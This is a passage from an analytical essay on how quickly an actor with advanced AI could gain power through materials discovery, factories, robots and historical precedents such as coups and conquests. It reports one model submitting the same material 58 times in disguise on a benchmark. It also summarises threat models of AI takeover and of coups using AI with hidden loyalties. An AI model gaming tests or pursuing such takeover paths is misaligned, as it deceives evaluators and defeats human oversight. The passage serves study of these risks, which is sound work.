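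Heating took most of the time, averaging 21 hours a cycle, while mixing, grinding and other handling took about 76 minutes per sample. If the robots did that handling instantly, a single sample would be ready only about 6% sooner. More furnaces would let the laboratory make more samples at once. At its actual rate of fewer than seven samples a day, it would need about 157 years to try all 380,000 of GNoME's stable crystals. Google DeepMind (2025) announced plans to open a British laboratory in 2026 that would make hundreds of materials a day. At 300 a day, the same list would take three and a half years.

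Robotic laboratories have produced some useful results by searching narrower sets of candidates. CRESt, a system at MIT, explored more than 900 chemical combinations and ran 3,500 tests to find a fuel-cell catalyst, MIT News reported in 2025. The catalyst achieved a record power density, but in a type of fuel cell that is rarely used.

These laboratories still need people. Sisson (2026) reports in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* that the A-Lab now iterates roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher, but alerts a graduate student when a rack jams or a sample spills. *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (2025) describes a similarly ordinary failure, in which 8 of 24 samples stuck so firmly to their crucibles that the researchers couldn't analyse them.

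Language models are also much better at proposing materials than at working out how to make them. Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench* tested seven models on finding new insulating materials that would help cool computer chips. The models found more than 500 that looked promising in calculations, but only one came with a plausible recipe. In one run, Claude Fable 5 submitted the same material 58 times, disguised as different ones. Newer models may write better recipes, but the recipes would still have to be tested in experiments that take hours and often cost hundreds of dollars each.

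Companies that want AI to discover materials are therefore building laboratories as well as models. Periodic Labs, one such company, called intelligence "necessary, but not sufficient" in its launch announcement (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI Scientists in the Lab*, 2025).

### From a sample to a product

In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or findings of a paper that had seemed to show AI speeding up the whole process from idea to product, and asked for the paper's withdrawal. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at MIT, had released it in November 2024, and leading economists had praised what looked like excellent evidence. The paper was about more than 1,000 scientists at a large American company's materials laboratory. He reported that those with an AI tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product innovations.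 These figures should carry no weight. The case also shows how easily an impressive claim can spread in this field, because outsiders can't check companies' private laboratory data.

In 2011 the US government estimated that a new class of material typically took 10 to 20 years to get from initial research to first use, and launched the Materials Genome Initiative to shorten that time. Much of it goes on learning to make the material consistently and finding out whether it lasts. Researchers made the first perovskite solar cells, which use a cheap crystal in place of silicon, in 2009. The British company Oxford PV sold its first commercial panels containing perovskite in 2024. Perovskites break down in heat and moisture, but buyers expect a panel to last 25 years. A standard test keeps panels hot and damp for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, so a team that needs eight rounds of improvement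 would spend almost a year on that test alone.

Robots can help with consistency and the first steps of scaling up. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes Rainbow, a laboratory whose robots ran 3,648 syntheses of tiny light-emitting perovskite crystals and then made them in batches 30 times as large. But a 30-fold increase would raise a one-gram batch to only 30 grams, and a factory may need tonnes.

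Lithium-ion batteries took even longer to spread. John Goodenough's group at Oxford identified the key material for one electrode in 1980, and Akira Yoshino built a prototype in Japan in 1985. Sony started selling the batteries in 1991. Electric cars first exceeded 10% of new car sales worldwide in 2022. If AI had produced Yoshino's design on the day of Goodenough's discovery, it would have saved 5 of the 42 years between 1980 and 2022. Cheap petrol and weak demand account for some of the rest, so a determined government could have moved faster. But the batteries also had to become cheaper, and their price fell by about 97% between 1991 and 2018, partly because manufacturers learned from making billions of them.

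### A factory for computer chips

Chip factories show how expensive and slow production can be. Building and equipping one for the latest chips costs $25 billion to $35 billion, according to TechSpot. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, announced its first factory in Arizona in 2020 and broke ground in 2021, according to Orion's *TSMC Announces Another $100B Arizona Expansion* (2026). The City of Phoenix says the factory has been in volume production since late 2024. Getting from announcement to volume production took more than four years, even though TSMC already knew how to make the chips and sent experienced staff from Taiwan.

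TSMC has finished the building for its second Arizona factory but doesn't expect volume production until 2027. It started building a third in April 2025, and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC starts construction its 1.6nm and 2nm-capable U.S. fab* gives a completion date between 2028 and 2030. After a building is ready, engineers need months to install the first machines and get them working together. A chip then takes roughly three months to make, so an engineer who changes an early step may wait that long to see the full effect.

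Exyte, a company that builds chip factories, estimates that building one takes about 19 months in Taiwan and 38 in the United States. Better planning and faster permits could therefore save a year or more, but the factories would still need a lot of capital. TSMC has raised its planned investment in Arizona from $12 billion to $265 billion, which the Department of Commerce (2026) says will pay for 12 facilities.

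A thief who copied all of TSMC's recipes would still need a factory and the machines that only ASML makes. Thinking can improve a chip's design or reduce the number of faulty chips, but those gains go mainly to companies that already own factories.

### Could molecular machines replace factories?

Some writers think a superintelligence could do without factories. The engineer Eric Drexler argued in *Engines of Creation* (1986) that machines the size of molecules could build products atom by atom. Living cells show that such machines are possible, because their ribosomes assemble proteins by following genetic instructions. Drexler proposed starting with designed proteins and using them to build stronger machines, which would then build better ones. Engineers could do much of the design by calculation before building anything, as long as they chose structures simple enough to analyse and left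 generous margins for error.

In a 2008 essay, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that a superintelligence could design the first proteins on a computer and get existing laboratories to make them. He imagined this taking about a week once the AI could predict how proteins fold. That timeline would require the very efficient learning he described in "That Alien Message".

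The argument depends on machines that copy themselves. In 2026 researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an AI system that moves individual molecules to make custom materials, according to AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026). But a single device that placed a million atoms a second would need 1.6 billion years to assemble a gram of carbon, which contains about 5 × 10²² atoms. Drexler imagined a machine of a billion atoms that worked at that speed and could therefore copy itself in 1,000 seconds. One such machine and its copies would together weigh a gram after about 46 doublings, which would take 13 hours.

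Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, objected that a mechanical hand can't place single atoms, because its fingers would be too big and the atoms would stick to them. Drexler answered that ribosomes build things without fingers. Smalley then made a better objection, pointing out that ribosomes and enzymes work in water and can't make steel or silicon chips. Soft machines in water can copy themselves, as living cells do, but nobody has shown how to get from them to hard machines that make industrial products.

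Calculation has limits too. Simulations of moving molecules advance about two femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second) per step, so simulating one millisecond takes about 500 billion steps. Predicted reaction speeds are also very sensitive to errors in the energy that a reaction needs. At room temperature, an error of 0.06 electronvolts changes the speed tenfold. Density functional theory is often wrong by two or three times that amount, which can make the predicted speed wrong by a factor of 100 or more.

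Drexler's best reply is that a designer needs to find only one design that works, and can search where predictions are reliable, as Gautier and others did when they made 15 of 16 compounds. Protein design supports this. In 2025 the developers of BindCraft, a program that designs proteins to attach to a chosen target, reported that 10% to 100% of its designs worked, depending on the target. But chemists understood Gautier's compounds because of decades of experiments, and BindCraft relies on AlphaFold, which was trained on measured protein structures. There is no comparable experimental record for self-copying molecular factories.

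AlphaFold succeeded at predicting protein shapes, but molecular factories did not follow. This suggests that folding was not the main obstacle, though it doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who had a much more general intelligence in mind. Each generation of machines would also have to work before it could build the next. Ten generations, each needing ten week-long trials, would take about two years. Those numbers are only an illustration, because nobody knows how many trials it would take. A superintelligence might need far fewer than human scientists would, but there is no evidence that it could finish the project in a week.

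### Readings for the laboratory and the factory

| Reading | Finding a material and making a sample | Producing it at scale |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of equipment to begin | Computing for predictions; often hundreds of dollars per experiment; a robotic laboratory to test hundreds of samples | $25 billion to $35 billion for a leading chip factory; much less for simpler products |
| Time per trial | About a day for a sample that needs a long heating cycle | Weeks for durability tests; about three months for a chip to pass through a factory; years to build one |
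| Trials in sequence | Dozens of rounds, each with many samples side by side | Many: 10 to 20 years from research to first use is typical |
| Checking without touching the world | Partial: 3 of 34 predicted compounds formed and were new in one test, but 15 of 16 in a familiar family | Poor for durability and for faults that appear only in mass production |
| Ceiling | Low without a factory, apart from selling or licensing the discovery | Very high for whoever controls a product others can't replace, though governments can find and seize a factory |

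## Robots and factories

An actor that wants its own factories has to pay for machines, energy and materials before it gets anything back, and each increase in output needs more of all three. That makes this the slowest route to start. It may also end up the largest, because machines can build more machines. Unlike a trading fund, whose profits stop growing when it gets too big for its market, an industry that makes its own robots, power stations and factories could keep doubling until it ran short of energy, materials or land. It could also build weapons as it grew.

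How soon an actor could gain power through robots and factories depends mostly on how much physical capital it starts with. American manufacturers used about $5.4 trillion of physical capital in 2022. If an automated industry doubled every year, an owner who began with $1 million of machines would need about 22 years to match that. An owner who began with $1 billion would need about 12 years, and a state that began with a tenth of the American total would need just over three.

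### Three stages

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe how physical production might speed up once AI can do most thinking. AI first watches human workers through phones or cameras and tells each person what to do. Later, robots take over the physical work, including making robots. Very small machines come last, if anyone can solve the problems that have so far kept molecular factories theoretical.

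Davidson and Hadshar expect all this to start later and go more slowly than the improvement of AI itself. A company that has trained a capable AI can run millions of copies at once, but it would need years to build millions of robots, even with a perfect design.

### Could AI direction raise output tenfold?

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI-directed human labour could raise physical output about tenfold. They multiply a gain of 2 from more productive workers, 3 from better-run firms and 2 from extra manual workers to get 12, which they round to 10. They call their work a rough research note and say they are unsure how large the gains would be.

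The figure for workers is based on studies in which the best workers in a firm produced 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. An AI with a camera can warn somebody about a wrong step, but it can't give a beginner an expert's manual skill. The novices in the biology laboratory trial got no clear benefit from AI, but they had to ask it for help. A system that watched them all day might do better.

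Top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm, but part of their lead comes from better machines and products, which advice alone won't supply. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2013) tested the effect of advice more directly by giving Indian textile plants free management consulting, and productivity rose by 17% in the first year. An AI could advise every plant every day, which no consultant can, but 17% is far below the top firms' 200% lead. Multiplying the gains from better firms and better workers also counts some of the improvement twice, since good firms tend to employ good workers.

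The extra workers, people whose office jobs AI has taken over, would need machines to work with. In the production function with equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, doubling labour without adding machines raises output by only a third. Night shifts would help, because the newcomers could use machines that now stand idle.

If the gains were 1.5, 1.5 and 1.3 instead, output would still roughly triple, which would take about 44 years in an economy growing at 2.5% a year. This would need no robots, so a government or large company with a workforce could begin as soon as the AI was good enough.

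### How fast machines can copy themselves

Suppose an actor owns $100 million of machines. Each year they produce new machines worth 80% of their own value, and 10% of the stock wears out. The stock therefore grows at 70% a year. If new machines start building others immediately, the doubling time is

ln 2 / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.99 years

If all the new machines stood idle until the end of the year, the stock would reach $170 million after one year and take 1.3 years to double.

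Davidson and Hadshar make a similar calculation with real figures. American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of capital. At that rate, they would take about two years to produce as much value as their capital is worth. Running factories day and night under better management might shorten that time.

They also compare a robot's cost with its earnings. A robot that cost $100,000 and did $240,000 of work a year would pay for itself in five months. Because nobody can build new factories that quickly, they settle on a longer doubling time of roughly a year, although in one passage they say "a few years". The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

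### Binder's calculation

A robot factory can't double on its own, because it needs steel, electricity and chips, and the suppliers of those need machines too. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, tries to account for the whole chain in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Binder uses US government tables from 2017 that record what 402 industries buy from one another. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings each industry holds.

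The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow. Suppose consumers get nothing and every industry grows at the same rate, g. Then for each good, yearly output must at least equal

amount used up in production + replacement of worn-out capital + g × existing capital made of that good

The maximum growth rate is the highest g at which some mix of industries can meet this condition for every good. With only one good, as in the $100 million example, 0.80 = 0.10 + g, so g is 0.70.

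Binder assumes that AI and robots can do all the work and that production methods otherwise stay as they were in 2017. The economy then doubles about once a year. A longer technical version, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), adds the main costs and delays one at a time. Its growth rates give these doubling times:

| What the calculation includes | Plants run as they do today | Plants staffed around the clock |
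|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Also the cost of robots and computing | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Also costlier mining and energy | 1.4 years | 1.0 year |
| Also delays in building and delivery | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| Also some output for consumers | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

Expensive robots weaken the result more than Binder's essay suggests. According to the essay, a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not significantly change the growth rate. In the technical version, the same rise lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 years to 2.1 at today's operating hours. That is still very fast by historical standards, but total growth over a decade drops from about 320-fold to about 27-fold.

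### Why the first doubling takes years

Annual doubling applies to an economy already reorganised around making machines. Machinery is 1.1% of American output today and would be 17.1% in Binder's fastest-growing economy, while construction would rise from 4.7% to 19.5%. Today's economy mostly produces consumer goods and services, and it can't use facilities such as hair salons to make machines.

Binder therefore finds that overall production would take several years to double the first time. Electricity generation, which is already large and needs a lot of capital to expand, would double in about four years and again in another two. Investors would compete for machine tools and construction workers, so the prices of physical goods would rise at first. Robot production would go from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

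Those several years begin only when AI can do all the work that people do, and Binder writes that current systems "are not close" to that. The economists Trammell and Korinek also conclude that growth would rise dramatically if machines could fully automate production, even without automating research. A person who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder shows such a growth explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is.

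### Robots in 2026

Factories had a record 5 million industrial robots in 2025, 9% more than the year before, according to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2026). They installed over 600,000 that year. At 9% a year, the stock takes eight years to double. Most of these robots are arms that repeat programmed movements in a fixed place.

The number of humanoid robots, which could use tools and buildings made for people, is growing much faster from a tiny base. IDC (2026), a market research firm, counted more than 18,000 shipped in 2025 and forecasts over 510,000 in 2030. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 for the first half of 2026. The Taiwanese news site DIGITIMES (2026) reports that Counterpoint's total had passed 38,000 by the end of September.

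Nobody has a reliable count of humanoid robot shipments. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives one figure of 19,100 for the first half of the year and another, from a Chinese industry group, of more than 30,000 for Chinese makers alone. Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, report more than 40,000, about twice the lowest figure. The groups may be using different definitions of a humanoid.

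Few of these robots do factory work. Counterpoint puts manufacturing at 13% of shipments and logistics at 5%, or about 4,000 robots in six months. More than 60% went to entertainment, research and the collection of training data.

Price is no longer the main obstacle. Unitree, a Chinese maker, sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500. In the first half of 2026, its rival AgiBot took in about $300 million and shipped 9,700 humanoids, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). That is an average of at most about $31,000 each, since some of the revenue probably came from other things.

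A cheap robot saves money only if it works well. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing a worker who costs $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock. Aitu, a Chinese company whose robots handle cloth in garment factories, expects its robots to take about 18 months, according to Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026). Lower Chinese wages explain part of the difference, but Aitu's robots can also do only a few narrow jobs.

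Reliability depends heavily on how predictable the job is. In one trial, a robot from another Chinese company completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error. On a car-parts line, the same model drilled threads into seat-belt components in as little as 12.9 seconds, compared with about 18 for a worker. Aitu reports a 97% success rate at separating pieces of one type of fabric. At one piece every 15 seconds, the robot would fail about once every eight minutes. These are the companies' own figures. Aitu's general manager told Xinhua that robots still can't run a whole production process without people.

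Unfamiliar places are much harder for robots. The American company Figure tested its humanoids on tidying rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes they had not seen before. They finished the whole task in 56% of trials, according to *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026). Fortune (2026) quotes an assessment that humanoids are still expensive to make, fragile and dependent on highly structured surroundings.

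### The shortage of training data

Figure's robots succeeded in only 9% of trials when the company trained their software without its recordings of human behaviour. Companies have to make such recordings because physical work has no equivalent of the internet's store of text. Nobody wrote down how hard to grip a wet glass or how a cable bends when someone pushes it through a hole.

Meta trained its Llama 3 language models on about 15 trillion tokens, which would take a person roughly 750 million hours to read. A thousand people steering robots by remote control full time would record about 2 million hours of movement a year. The comparison is crude, because an hour of movement holds more information than an hour of reading and robots can learn partly from ordinary video. Still, it shows why companies use so many of their robots to collect data.

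More thinking could reduce the shortage. A better learner would need fewer examples, and a better simulator would let robots practise on a computer, although cloth, cables and friction are hard to simulate accurately. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job would already have the spatial reasoning and quick control to operate a robot. His best evidence is that people have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, so a clumsy machine can do skilled work if a capable mind controls it. This makes the body a smaller obstacle than it looks, but it doesn't show that an AI would learn to control a robot from remote work alone.

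### Willow Run

The American war effort in the 1940s gives a sense of how fast industry can change when money and permits are no obstacle. In spring 1941 Ford broke ground at Willow Run, Michigan, on a plant to mass-produce the B-24, a four-engined bomber. The plant completed only a few dozen bombers in 1942, but by 1944 it was finishing about one an hour.

Ford took about three years to get from bare ground to full production, even with government money, a bomber that already flew and decades of experience with assembly lines. It struggled to find and house tens of thousands of workers. It also had to redraw the original manufacturer's plans and make thousands of heavy steel dies for shaping parts, while the military kept changing the design. AI could have done the redrawing quickly, and robots would not have needed housing, but machine tools would still have had to cut the dies.

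American output of military aircraft rose from about 6,000 in 1940 to about 96,000 in 1944. That is four doublings in four years, the pace that Binder expects of a mature robot economy. But the country's total output rose by only about three quarters over the same period, because the aircraft industry took workers, metal and machine tools from everything else. Carmakers, for instance, stopped making civilian cars in early 1942. One favoured industry can grow very fast long before the whole economy doubles, as Binder's model also predicts. Such growth may be enough to gain power, since a state preparing for war needs drones and shells more than it needs to double its output of everything.

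### Delays, permits and missing links

Construction time slows growth in the model less than one might expect. Builders spend the money gradually, so the average dollar is spent only about half the construction period before the factory is finished, or about 14 months for a large American factory. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the doubling time is 1.2 years with a one-year wait for buildings and about five weeks for equipment, and about 1.4 years with a two-year wait for buildings. The longer wait is probably closer to present conditions, because a finished plant may stand idle for years before it gets a grid connection.

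Binder accepts that regulation would slow the build-out but doubts it would stop it. If one American state banned the robots, companies would build in a neighboring one, and a country that allowed them would soon be much richer than one that did not. This is a good argument that some government would eventually allow the robots, but it gives little indication of how soon, and it doesn't help an actor that has to hide. A large factory needs land, power lines and deliveries, and a government can find it, cut off its electricity or bomb it.

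The model already includes scarce machine tools, which are one reason the first doubling takes so long. It also partly accounts for weak links by assuming that no industry can replace one input with another, which is stricter than the elasticity of 0.3 in Jones and Tonetti. But it treats each industry as a single block, which can obscure dependence on a machine that only one company knows how to make. ASML's chip-making machines are a small part of the machinery industry, yet the chips that control the robots may depend on them. If ASML could expand by only 20% a year, the industry's average growth rate would be a poor guide to how fast robots could multiply.

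Some jobs, such as repairing old equipment by touch in a cramped space, may be hard to automate for years. Binder answers that if people had to do one task in 20, production could still grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because everyone freed from the other 19 could move to the remaining one. If people must do one task in four, the same reasoning gives only a fourfold rise. The reasoning also assumes that the freed workers can learn the remaining job. A former accountant could soon carry boxes or plug in cables, but would need years to become a high-voltage electrician.

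### The five readings

| Reading | AI directing human workers | Robots building robots |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of equipment to begin | Phones or cameras, plus control of existing workplaces | About $13,500 for one small humanoid; factories, mines and power stations for an industry that can copy itself |
| Time per trial | Minutes for one task; weeks or months for a new way of running a plant | Seconds for a grip; months or years for a new factory |
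| Trials in sequence | Several rounds of reorganisation in each plant | Many: each generation of machines must work before it can build the next |
| Checking without touching the world | Partial: software can test a schedule but not a worker's skill | Good for layouts and rigid parts; poor for cloth, cables, wear and breakdowns |
| Ceiling | Perhaps 3 to 10 times today's physical output | Probably the highest of any route, limited by energy, materials and what rivals allow |

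## What history shows about power gained with little capital

Nobody has yet tried to take power with a great deal of AI and few machines. The nearest evidence comes from people who gained power while owning little of what they used. This section compares what they owned at the start, how long they took and what they borrowed from others. The three cases are wartime code-breaking, the Spanish and Portuguese conquests, and coups. All three needed far less physical capital than the atomic bomb, which required enormous factories and serves as a baseline.

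### The atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project employed many of the best physicists of its time, but it spent most of its money on making fuel for the bombs. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* lists spending through the end of 1945, using figures from the official history of the US Atomic Energy Commission.

| Site or activity | Spending | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee (enriched uranium) | $1,188 million | 63% |
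| Hanford, Washington (plutonium) | $390 million | 21% |
| Special operating materials | $103 million | 5% |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico (bomb design) | $74 million | 4% |
| Other research and development | $70 million | 4% |
| Government overhead and heavy water plants | $64 million | 3% |
| Total | $1,890 million | 100% |

Los Alamos, the other research and a laboratory at Oak Ridge together cost $171 million, or 9% of the total. If all that research had been free, the project would still have cost about $1.7 billion. The towns that housed the workers show a similar imbalance. By 1945 about 75,000 people lived in Oak Ridge and 15,000 in Richland, next to Hanford, but only 6,000 in Los Alamos, according to the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?*

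Better thinking might have saved more than the Manhattan Project's research budget by showing which plants to build. The army built two huge uranium plants, for $512 million and $478 million, that used different methods because nobody knew which method would work in time. After the war the government relied on one plant and mostly closed the other. But the uranium in the Hiroshima bomb had passed through both, so even a perfect planner in 1943 might have needed both.

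The Soviet atomic bomb project shows roughly what happens when a country doesn't have to work out the design itself. Soviet spies obtained a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, but the Soviet Union didn't test its near-copy until August 1949. It first had to find enough uranium and build a reactor and a plant to make plutonium.

The American bomb project took about three years from the army's takeover in 1942 to the first test in July 1945, roughly as long as Ford needed to get its Willow Run plant to full production. Because copper was scarce, the project borrowed more than 14,000 tons of silver from the US Treasury to wind magnets. Brookings estimates that it cost $20 billion in 1996 prices up to August 1945, while the US spent $64 billion on tanks and $3.3 trillion on the whole war. So a rich state could build the bomb with well under 1% of its war spending, but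 hardly anyone else could have built it.

### Code-breaking at Bletchley Park

Britain's wartime code-breakers at Bletchley Park, a country house north of London, got far more from thinking. Germany's Enigma machine scrambled messages with rotating wheels and a plugboard, which together had about 159 billion billion possible settings. Alan Turing and Gordon Welchman designed a machine, the bombe, that used logic and a guessed fragment of a message to rule out impossible settings. Their reasoning made the search about 150 trillion times smaller, leaving about a million combinations of wheel order and position to check.

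The codebreaking still needed people and equipment. Bletchley and its outstations had nearly 10,000 staff by 1945. The sites had over 200 bombes, each weighing about a ton, and ten Colossus computers for a different German cipher. But this was small compared with the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*.

Bletchley also depended heavily on other people's work. Polish mathematicians had first broken Enigma in 1932 and gave their methods to Britain and France in July 1939. Radio operators across Britain and abroad intercepted the messages. When the German navy added a fourth wheel to its Atlantic submarines' Enigma machines in February 1942, Bletchley could not read those submarines' messages for about ten months. It broke them again with the help of papers that British sailors took from a sinking submarine, and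 two of the sailors drowned.

The navy needed ships and aircraft to make use of decoded messages, which helped it steer convoys around submarines or send warships and aircraft to attack them. Poland had read German messages for much of the 1930s, yet its army collapsed within about five weeks in 1939. In May 1941 British commanders on Crete knew from decoded Enigma messages that German paratroops were coming, and roughly when and where, but they lost the island in under two weeks.

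Harry Hinsley, who worked at Bletchley and later led the official history of British intelligence, thought code-breaking shortened the war by at least two years. Nobody can test that estimate, and the atomic bomb might have ended a longer war anyway. If he was even partly right, the 10,000 people at Bletchley had an enormous effect, but they did it by improving the use of forces that millions of others had built and manned.

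### Conquest by small forces

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI development, treats three conquests as precedents for an AI takeover. In 1519 Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men and 13 horses, and a little over two years later he had taken the capital of an empire of several million people. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire with 168 soldiers and captured its emperor at their first meeting. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, seized important ports around the Indian Ocean between 1506 and 1513, sometimes from enemies with more cannons.

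Kokotajlo thinks better weapons explain only part of the invaders' success. He doubts 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had trained them, given them his equipment and gone home. He attributes the rest to strategy and diplomacy, which the invaders had learned from experience. Pizarro could study what Cortés had done, and the Portuguese had spent a century seizing ports and building forts along the African coast.

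An AI might therefore need only a moderate advantage over its opponents. Kokotajlo suggests that it could advise one side in a human conflict and end up in charge of the winners. The AI would not need new weapons or more strength than the rest of the world combined.

Historians give much more of the credit to Cortés's native allies. By Kokotajlo's own figures, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors at the final assault, so Spaniards made up roughly 1% of his army. *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021), by the archaeologist David Carballo, argues that the conquest would have been impossible without these allies. The most important was Tlaxcala, a state that had resisted the Aztecs for decades. It supplied tens of thousands of warriors, as well as food and a refuge.

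Cortés badly needed the refuge after the night of 30 June 1520, when Aztec warriors killed half the Spaniards as they tried to slip out of the capital, according to University of Warwick lecture notes. The historian Matthew Restall reports in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* that native people saw the conflict as a civil war in which the Spaniards played a secondary part. The Tlaxcaltecs had their own aims and misjudged what would follow. Carballo explains that victorious states in central Mexico usually taxed the losers and otherwise left them alone, whereas Spain meant to rule directly.

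Disease also helped Cortés and Pizarro. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital after the Spaniards had fled, and it killed the new emperor. Pizarro arrived during a plague and a civil war. Kokotajlo answers that smallpox also killed Cortés's allies, that Cortés had got far before it spread, and that no epidemic helped Albuquerque.

Ships better explain Albuquerque's power. The political scientist J. C. Sharman, in *Empires of the Weak*, argues that Europeans had no general military superiority at the time and dominated the sea largely because Asia's land powers took little interest in it. The article *Myths of military revolution* adds that Europeans deferred to the powerful states they met. Albuquerque held ports and left the inland empires alone. His attack on Aden, which guarded the entrance to the Red Sea, failed in 1513, so even his plan to control the ocean's trade remained incomplete.

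Kokotajlo later read several history books and reported in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* that his overall opinion had not changed. The evidence about allies weakens his argument less than it first seems to, because he already counts winning allies as part of the invaders' skill. But given those allies, Cortés's conquest is evidence that a newcomer can exploit a war between others, which is much easier than beating an empire with 500 men.

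Another weakness is how long the conquest took. Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in an afternoon, but the Spaniards took another 40 years, until 1572, to end Inca resistance.

### Coups

Coup plotters take over an army that taxpayers have already paid for. Edward Luttwak's 1968 book *Coup d'État: A Practical Handbook* describes a coup as the infiltration of "a small but critical segment of the state apparatus", which the plotters then use to cut the government off from the rest. They don't have to defeat the army as long as most of it stays out of the way. Luttwak thought coups worked best where few people took part in politics, power was concentrated in one centre and no foreign government had much influence.

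In 1969, about 70 young officers and soldiers led by Muammar Gaddafi seized Libya in a few hours while the king was abroad. They owned almost nothing, but their positions in the army gave them access to its weapons, barracks and radios.

Coups also have better data than any other kind of case here. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, counted 457 attempts in 94 countries, and 227 (49.7%) succeeded. They count only illegal and open attempts by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove the head of government, and they treat an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. The success rate was 46% in the Middle East, 48% in the Americas, 52% in Africa and 56% in Asia. In Europe, four of only 12 attempts succeeded.

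These odds don't apply to everyone who might consider a coup. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* argues that plotters act only when they have some assurance of success, because failure can mean prison, exile or death. In its data, countries averaged about one attempt every 25 years. Officers who thought their chances were poor mostly didn't try, so they aren't in the data.

Powell and Thyne also leave out plots that never became open attempts, partly because governments invent plots to justify repression. When they checked earlier lists of coups, they rejected 167 events because nobody had openly tried to take power. If all 167 had been real plots that failed, the success rate would drop from 50% to 36%. Some were surely invented, but counting undiscovered plots would lower the rate further. A dataset from the Cline Center at the University of Illinois does include thwarted conspiracies.

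Coups still often succeed. Powell counts 13 attempts in Africa from 2021 to 2023, eight of them successful, according to Index on Censorship. Outsiders can stop them, though. ADF Magazine reports that an attempt in Benin in late 2025 failed after regional forces and Nigeria's air force stepped in. In August 2026 soldiers attacked the airport in Niger's capital. Janes says another attempt there might fail because of a loyal presidential guard and the intervention of Africa Corps, a Russian force. The Egmont Institute's *Moody Mutiny or Coup Attempt in Niger?* (2026) raises the possibility that the airport attack was only a mutiny, while Powell and Thyne tentatively added it to their list of coup attempts.

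### Replacing the people a coup needs

Coups almost never happen in mature democracies. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) attributes this to soldiers who are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Even plotters who control the streets need cooperation. In the Kapp Putsch of March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin, but officials refused to work for the new government and a general strike shut down the city. The putsch collapsed within a week. The Soviet plotters of August 1991 included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, but they failed after three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament.

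Forethought argues that advanced AI could remove this protection in three ways. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey one person. The head of an AI company could build systems with a hidden loyalty. Those systems would pass the loyalty on to the systems they helped design, and an army could eventually buy some of these. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it for hacking, political strategy and weapons design. After any of these, a strike like the one in Berlin might achieve little, because AI could do the strikers' jobs.

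The argument depends on AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, and the first two paths also require governments and armies to have handed much of their work to AI. Forethought acknowledges this and notes that hidden loyalties in 2025 systems were basic and easy to discover. Auditors may get better at finding them, but they could fall behind if the company they are auditing has much better AI than they do.

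In another of Forethought's paths, somebody secretly builds a private army of robots. This path looks slower than the rest because it needs factories, which take a long time to build and are hard to hide. The paths that use weapons the state has already bought need much less capital, so they could become possible sooner.

Forethought notes that past coups succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. These coups may be a poor guide to automated armies. Human soldiers often hold back because they don't know which side their colleagues will take. Thousands of copies of the same AI might all obey an illegal order or all refuse it, so the outcome could depend more on how developers trained the AI than on how many machines the plotters controlled. Forethought recommends that armies buy from several independent suppliers, which would make it harder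 for one hidden loyalty to spread through all their weapons.

### Counting the failures

| Case | Owned at the start | Time taken | Borrowed from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | The budget and industry of the richest state at war | About 3 years | Treasury silver, private firms, foreign scientists |
| Bletchley Park | Skilled people and, later, a few hundred machines | Months for the first regular results; about 2 years for submarine messages | Polish methods, radio stations, the armed forces |
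| Cortés in Mexico | About 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons | A little over 2 years | Most of an army, food and refuge |
| Successful coups | Positions inside the state | Usually hours or days | The army and the civil service |

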